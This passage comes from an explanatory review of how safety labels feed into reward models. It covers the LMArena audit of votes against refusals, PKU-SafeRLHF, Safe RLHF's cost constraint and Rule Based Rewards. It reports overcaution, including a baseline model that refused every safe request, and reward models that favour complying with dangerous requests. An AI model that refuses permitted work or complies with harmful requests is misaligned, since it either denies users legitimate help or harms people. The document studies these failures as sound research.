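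Preference labels record only an order, so a psychiatrist who always scores replies two points lower than another would still choose the same reply from any pair. The study therefore shows that expert scores are a poor basis for a fixed safety threshold, but it is weaker evidence of how often the psychiatrists would disagree in a direct comparison. Reliability can also be low because the replies are similar in quality. The psychiatrists' ratings were typically only about half a point from the reply's average.

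Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.602 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations and 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small on a five-point scale.

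The interviews also showed that the three psychiatrists had different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not seek help. The third looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances. All three had reasonable positions, and an average of their scores may describe a reply that none of them would choose.

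A developer could resolve part of the disagreement about boundaries by rewriting the rubric. The new version could require an explicit statement that the user is talking to an AI, or say that a suggestion to see a professional is enough. The psychiatrists' scores would then probably move closer together. But someone would have to choose between the two standards, and that choice depends on how much risk and interruption users should accept.

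### Votes against refusals

The audits described so far start with judgements of harm. Another approach is to check ordinary preference labels for safety judgements that nobody requested. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding such patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. They applied it to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

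1. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers. The researchers subtract one reply's numbers from the other's, which leaves a description of how the two differ.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that has to rebuild its input from a few active features. Each dataset gets 32 features, and about four are active for any pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in plain words, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if the results match the feature.
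4. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after allowing for the difference in length.

The features explain a good part of people's choices. They predicted those choices with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In one dataset, annotators wrote down reasons for some of their choices. The reason matched at least one of the features active for the pair in 60% of those cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

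In votes from LMArena, the public comparison site now called Arena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Avoiding sexual content lowered it by 14 points. When the researchers read examples in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found that the losing reply had often correctly refused a toxic request, while the winner had complied.

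Annotators for HH-RLHF had the opposite preference. A reply that complied with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win. This difference is unsurprising, since Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to identify harm and LMArena's visitors vote for whichever reply they like. But developers often combine preference datasets, and if refusals win 70% of comparisons in one and 30% in another of the same size, the combined labels contain no overall preference about refusing.

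Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and people had voted for the unsafe reply. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, and tested both on RewardBench 2, a newer edition of the reward-model benchmark.

With the original votes, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. Random errors can't push a reward model below guessing, so the votes must have contained a systematic preference for unsafe replies. After 1,000 votes were reversed, accuracy rose to 46.2%, a gain of about 37 percentage points, which the researchers report as 37%. Scores in other areas, including mathematics and instruction following, didn't change noticeably.

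The corrected reward model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions. The experiment didn't train a chatbot on the reward model's scores, so it doesn't show how such a chatbot would behave. A strong refusal feature also doesn't guarantee that the refusal was right. If some of the 1,000 users had asked reasonable questions, reversing their votes would reward the kind of needless refusal that Chehbouni and colleagues found. Someone should read a sample of the pairs before reversing them, and test the new model on safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

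Developers can also misread a feature that predicts annotators' choices. In a dataset of comparisons from several countries, replies that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically central or left-leaning, so they probably didn't object to the subject. The examples suggest that they disliked hearing about sustainability when they had asked about something else. A developer who assumed that they opposed sustainability might change labels that were right.

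### Choosing a remedy

Suppose a safety policy bans code that "exposes" passwords, and three annotators approve a login fix that writes passwords to a private log file. Each of these identical labels requires a different response.

| Why she approved the fix | How the developer can find out | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She didn't notice the logging line | She changes her label when someone points to the line | Train her, or give the task to someone who reads code |
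| She saw the line but thought that a private file didn't count as exposure | She changes her label when the policy mentions log files | Rewrite the policy and relabel similar cases |
| She understands the rule but thinks it too strict for a test machine | She keeps her opinion after reading the new policy | Decide whose judgement the policy should follow, and record the objection |

It makes sense to check for these in order, because pointing out a missed line is quick and there is no reason to debate values with someone who hasn't seen it. Retraining is the wrong response to the third annotator. It may persuade her to give the approved label, but that would hide her disagreement from the developer.

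Rewriting a policy often involves settling a question of values. For example, banning passwords from all log files protects users but inconveniences programmers who want to test their code. The developer should make such choices openly, ideally after hearing from the people a mistake in either direction would hurt. For mental health replies, that includes users who might be harmed by bad advice and users who might give up after a cold refusal.

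Some disagreements don't need a single answer. Movva and colleagues found that preferences for paragraphs or bulleted lists varied more between annotators than any other preference they measured. They suggest adapting replies to each user on harmless matters like this, but not on political or other value-laden ones. A model can't personalize its rules about dangerous requests, because the harm may fall on someone other than the user.

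### From labels to behaviour

An audit of labels alone can't measure how much label errors affect a model, and the number of suspect labels doesn't reliably predict it. Reversing 1,000 votes raised a reward model's safety accuracy by 37 points, whereas removing from HH-RLHF every prompt that contained an identity term made little difference to how well models distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones.

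Other rewards in a model's training could limit the effect of votes against refusals, as the main reward limited flattery before the GPT-4o update. They could also make the effect worse. If a verifier rewards working code and never penalises the model for failing to refuse, the model may learn to comply with dangerous programming requests even though its safety labels are sound.

Only two studies in this section trained models on the labels they examined. Chehbouni and colleagues trained small language models from 2023 or earlier, and Movva and colleagues trained a reward model. Neither study combined the labels with verifiable rewards. A more informative experiment would train one model on the original safety labels and another on the corrected ones, with the same verifiable rewards included in both runs, then compare how often each model complies with dangerous requests and how often it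 refuses harmless ones.

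## Training that keeps safety judgements separate

LMArena's visitors voted against refusals because they chose the reply they liked, and LMArena did not ask them which one was safe. Developers can ask about safety in a separate question and keep those answers apart from other preferences during training.

### Two questions about every pair

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe a public dataset that does this. It contains 44,600 prompts, safety labels for 265,000 prompt-and-reply pairs, and 166,800 comparisons between two replies. Annotators work in three steps:

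1. They check each reply, together with its prompt, against 19 categories of harm, such as violence, cybercrime, privacy violation and psychological harm. A reply counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
2. They grade the severity of each unsafe reply.
3. They compare two replies to the same prompt and record which is more helpful and, as a separate answer, which is less harmful.

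Annotators label each reply individually, so the dataset can record that both replies in a pair are unsafe, whereas HH-RLHF recorded only which of the two was worse.

| Severity | Definition | Share of unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight or limited harm that people can deal with themselves | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals, possibly death, that calls for professional or government help | 72.5% |
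| Severe | Large-scale harm to groups that calls for national or international resources | 14% |

Under these definitions, a reply that could get one person killed usually counts as moderate, so it would get no extra scrutiny from a developer who reserved that for severe cases.

GPT-4 labels each item first, and annotators see its verdict and reasoning before they decide. This saves time, but people may adopt GPT-4's mistakes. Crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time, so they didn't simply copy it. Even the project manager and the researchers agreed with each other only 88.2% of the time.

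Annotators can also discard questions that need expert knowledge of programming. They might well have discarded the login request, so a dataset like this is a poor guide to code that leaks passwords.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, tested whether separate questions make labelling more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Early consultations suggested that crowdworkers might struggle to understand the separation, so the researchers wrote two annotation guides. They had also kept only the 70 of about 200 candidates whose answers matched their own at least 90% of the time. The approval rate therefore partly measures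 how well annotators had learned the researchers' view of harm.

### Safe RLHF: a limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues train two models on these labels. A reward model gives each reply a helpfulness score R, and a cost model gives it a harm score C, which should be positive for unsafe replies and negative for safe ones. For a pair in which reply A is more harmful than reply B, the cost model's loss is

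−ln s(C_A − C_B) − ln s(t_A C_A) − ln s(t_B C_B)

Here s is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and t is +1 for a reply that annotators called unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two replies in the right order, and the other two put each reply on the correct side of zero. Of the two unsafe login fixes described earlier, the one that writes passwords to a public page might have a cost of 3, and the one that writes them to a private file might have a cost of 1. A cost of 0 means a 50% chance that annotators would call the reply unsafe, and a cost of −3 means about a 5% chance.

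The language model then trains on a constrained objective:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The researchers set the margin d by hand. It was 0 in their first round of training and 3 in the next two, so in the later rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

To enforce the limit, training rewards each reply with R − λC, where the multiplier λ sets how heavily harm counts against the reply. Suppose the fix that logs passwords has R = 2 and C = 1, and a safe but duller fix has R = 1 and C = −1. At λ = 0.3 the logging fix scores 1.7 and the safe one 1.3, but at λ = 1 they score 1 and 2, respectively. The safe fix scores higher whenever λ is above 0.5.

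The algorithm keeps adjusting this price:

new ln λ = old ln λ + αλ(average C + d)

With d = 3, a step size α of 0.04 and λ at 1, an average cost of −1 exceeds the limit and raises λ to 1.08. An average cost of −5 is within the limit and lowers λ to 0.92, so helpfulness counts for more in the next update.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, over three rounds and wrote new attack prompts before the second and third. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's replies to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Helpfulness ratings also rose. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights for the harm penalty, between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the two goals as well, according to GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight close to the multiplier's final value could give a similar result, so the method's main advantage is probably that it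 finds a suitable weight without a search.

Ji and colleagues compared separate labels with overall preferences on three newer versions of the experiment. With a model based on Llama 2, training on separate labels produced replies that beat the starting model's on harmlessness 94.0% of the time, against 88.6% with overall preferences. On helpfulness, the figures were 87.4% and 84.3%. But they used Safe RLHF with the separate labels and ordinary RLHF with the overall preferences, so the algorithm may account for some of the difference.

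The average cost can stay within its limit even when a few replies are unsafe. If 98 replies have a cost of −4 and two have a cost of +20, the average is −3.52, which passes. Dai and colleagues first required every reply to be safe, but switched to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every reply.

### Two reward models and a rule for choosing between them

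*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta had also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For the safety model, Meta used its own safety labels and the harmless part of HH-RLHF, with about 10% helpfulness data mixed in. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the preferred replies in that harmless part were often confused or harmful themselves, so separating the models does not remove the errors from the labels.

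A developer with two scores needs a rule for choosing between them. One option is to use the safety score if the prompt looks risky or if the safety score falls below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.2:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix that logs passwords | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe fix | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

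The login request doesn't look risky, so only the threshold stops the logging fix from scoring highest. If the safety model slightly overrates that fix and gives it 0.25, its reward jumps to 0.9. Small errors near the threshold can thus change the reward a lot, whereas they would change a weighted sum only slightly. Still, the threshold gives some protection on ordinary prompts. DeepSeek-R1's training lacked this protection because it sent each prompt to either the helpfulness model or the safety model.

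### Rule Based Rewards: written rules in place of most safety labels

Safety labels go out of date when a policy changes, and annotators fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, give an example from OpenAI. Some annotators favoured replies to messages about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users elsewhere. The researchers' alternative puts the rules directly into the reward:

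1. They write a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, and a behaviour policy, which says how the model should respond to each kind. It should refuse a request for malware briefly, decline a request for self-harm methods with empathy, and comply with safe requests that merely touch on a dangerous subject.
2. They break the behaviour policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". Rules state which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable.
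3. A language model grades each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions on 518 replies that they had labelled by hand. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.
4. A language model writes four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. The rules determine their order, so nobody has to rank them.
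5. A program fits weights that make the total reward follow that order.

The total reward is a simple sum, in which f stands for the grader's numbers and w for the weights:

total reward = helpful-only reward + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The helpful-only reward comes from a reward model whose training data contained no unsafe requests and whose annotators judged nothing but helpfulness. Some of the numbers f combine several propositions, for instance into the probability that a reply is ideal. There are only about 20 for each type of response, so fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. For each pair of replies, the program minimises

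max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

This loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1 point. Suppose a developer adds the proposition "the code writes passwords to a log". The helpful-only reward is 3 for a charming fix that logs passwords and 1 for a plain, safe fix. The grader's probabilities that the proposition is true are 0.95 for the logging fix and 0.02 for the safe one. With a weight of −2, the logging fix still scores higher, at 1.10 against 0.96. With a weight of −4, the logging fix scores −0.80 and the safe fix 0.92, so the safe fix leads by 1.72 and the loss is zero.

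Mu and colleagues compared this method with a baseline trained on human safety labels for the same set of prompts. Annotators who had worked with similar policies for months rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7. Researchers who knew the policies well then judged the final models without knowing which was which:

| Training | Replies with no unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
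| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human labels produced the safest model, while training on rules produced one that refused far fewer safe requests. OpenAI's summary score, which counts both kinds of error equally, is 97.1 for the rule-trained model and 91.7 for the one trained on human labels. The model with no safety training scores 95.8, higher than the safest model, so the score is a poor guide to what a developer might want. If one percentage point of unsafe replies is more than about 4.5 times as bad as one point of needless refusals, the model trained on human labels is better than the rule-trained one.

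The safety column also overstates how safe all three models are, because only about a fifth of the test requests called for a refusal. A separate test used 790 unsafe requests from real conversations. In that test, 96.0% of the rule-trained model's replies contained no unsafe content, compared with 99.8% for the human-labelled model and 69.3% for the helpful-only one. The human-labelled model answered 95.5% of the safe requests from XSTest and the rule-trained model answered 99.5%, a much smaller gap than in the main evaluation. The automatic grader in these tests used the same propositions as the training reward, though other graders gave a similar ranking.

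The first version of the human baseline refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the labels contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but this imbalance was enough to make it score refusing nearly as high as helping. The researchers added more examples of bad refusals before making the comparison.

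Neither Mu and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues included rewards from a verifier. In mixed training, a developer would have to fit the weights to the whole reward, including the verifier's part. The weight of −4 was large enough when helpfulness was the only competing reward, but if the logging fix also earns 2 points for passing the unit tests and the safe fix fails them, the logging fix leads again by 1.20 to 0.92.

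### What later work has added

Several later methods change how training enforces the safety limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model stays within its limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high probability. This guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so if the cost model doesn't score logged passwords as harmful, a language model can meet the limit and still leak them.

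*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which could expose rare harmful replies that an average hides. SafeDPO trains directly on labelled data, without reinforcement learning. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the language model generates its reply, without changing the model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends separate labels and the adjustable multiplier to models that process images.

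Developers also train models on written principles, often called a constitution. In Constitutional AI (2022), a language model chooses between replies using principles such as preferring the less harmful one, and its choices become training data. Mu and colleagues object that such a general principle leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. Oesterling and colleagues quote a principle that asks for outputs that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making this principle more precise means deciding whose understanding of those words should prevail.

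### Measuring safety labels during training

Safety labels need their own error rate, because when they are a small share of the data, mistakes in them barely change the overall rate. Suppose 1% of labels concern safety and 20% of those are wrong. If 10% of the other labels are wrong, the overall error rate is 10.1%, compared with 9.9% if every safety label were right.

A developer can measure annotators' error rate by hiding seeded items, which are replies with known answers, among their ordinary work. If annotators miss 15 of 300 unsafe items, the miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. The known answers should come from several reviewers who agree and can cite the rule they applied. Otherwise, the measured error rate will include reasonable disagreement.

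The full audit has six parts:

| Check | What the developer does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded unsafe replies | Hides 300 among the ordinary items | How often annotators miss harm |
| Seeded safe replies | Hides 300 that look risky but aren't | How often annotators raise false alarms |
| Repeats | Shows 200 items again some days later | Whether annotators keep to their answers |
| Rewordings | Shows 200 items in new words with the same meaning | Whether wording changes the verdict |
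| Double labelling | Has two people separately label every suspected severe case | How often one person's label would have been wrong |
| Reward test | Scores pairs whose right order is known | Whether the reward reflects the policy |

False alarms can outnumber misses even when both rates look low. If 100 of the 1,000 safety items are unsafe, a 5% miss rate leaves 5 of them unflagged and 95 flagged. A 10% false-alarm rate wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe items, so nearly half of the 185 flagged items are harmless. A model trained on these labels could learn to refuse too often.

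Showing annotators the same items twice helps to explain why they miss unsafe ones. Annotators who overlook a random 5% of unsafe items each time will change their answers on about 9.5% of the unsafe items. Annotators who misread the policy will miss the same items both times. A high miss rate with steady answers therefore suggests a problem with the policy or the annotators' training, which extra labels from the same people won't fix. If the repeated item is reworded, someone should first confirm that the new version is as dangerous as the original.

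Rare severe cases need extra attention because a general sample contains too few of them. If only 20 of the 300 seeded items are severe and annotators miss one, the miss rate is again 5%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 24%. Double labelling helps less when annotators make the same mistakes. Two people who each miss 5% of cases independently would both miss only 0.25%, but that rises to about 2.6% if half of their misses come from the same gap in the policy.

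Developers also need a way to find the severe replies that two people should label. A first annotator who calls a dangerous reply safe will never send it for a second opinion, so the selection should also use the prompt's topic and an automatic classifier. The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained separated safe from unsafe replies with 93% accuracy but identified only 64% of the severe replies as severe. A developer should therefore set such a classifier to flag far more replies than are likely to be severe.

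Accurate labels can still produce a bad reward, as OpenAI's refuse-everything model shows. A reward model that always prefers refusals is correct on every unsafe request but wrong on every safe one. A reward test should therefore include both unsafe requests, where the refusal should score higher, and safe ones, where the helpful answer should. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the two groups separately for this reason. The test should use the total reward, since a correct safety score has no effect if helpfulness or a passed unit test outweighs it.

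The developer should repeat the test as the language model changes. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 95.6% of replies correctly in the first round but only 84.5% in the second, after the language model had become safer and the researchers had added harder prompts. The cost model hadn't necessarily got worse, because the test data had changed, but the first figure would have been a poor guide to its accuracy in the second round. New seeded items should also come from the current language model's replies.

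### Objections to separation

Critics can object that separation fixes the trade-off between safety and helpfulness in advance. Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier during training, but only to meet what *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls a "predefined safety threshold". Whether a model meets that threshold also depends on the mixture of prompts. If a model's average cost is −5 on ordinary prompts and −1 on hostile ones, its average on an even mixture is −3, which just meets a limit of −3. With 70% hostile prompts, the same model averages −2.2 and fails.

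An overall preference contains a trade-off too, and changing that trade-off takes new labels. With separate scores, a developer can change the threshold or the weights and train again. Mu and colleagues tried this with hand-set weights. When they multiplied the weights by 10, the model became about as safe as the one trained on human labels and still refused far fewer safe requests. The developer should keep the threshold open to revision and publish it with the mixture of prompts behind it.

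Written rules also contain mistakes, and a grader applies each one to every reply. If OpenAI's policy had required a US hotline number, training would have rewarded giving that number to users in every country. OpenAI's evaluators might have missed the mistake, because they judged replies by the same policy. Anyone can at least read a rule and check it for mistakes, and correcting one takes a single edit instead of thousands of new labels. Finding mistakes requires reviewers who didn't write the policy, including people from the places and groups it affects.

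Harms that depend on tone and context are harder to handle, though rules can address part of the problem. OpenAI's propositions check for judgemental language, and its policy asks for empathy in replies about self-harm. The style of those replies was poor at first and improved when the researchers included more prompts about self-harm in training. However, Mu and colleagues say their method suits behaviour that is easy to break into explicit statements, and Dai and colleagues' method covers only single exchanges. Neither would readily detect flattery that causes harm over weeks, as in the GPT-4o case.

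Context can also change whether the same reply is safe. A line that logs passwords may be acceptable on a test machine with invented accounts and dangerous on a live site. A rule based only on the code gives both cases the same score, so the grader needs the whole conversation. If the user hasn't said where the code will run, the policy should specify whether the model asks or assumes a live site. People should still review a sample of complete conversations without a checklist, because they may notice a harm that the rules don't cover.
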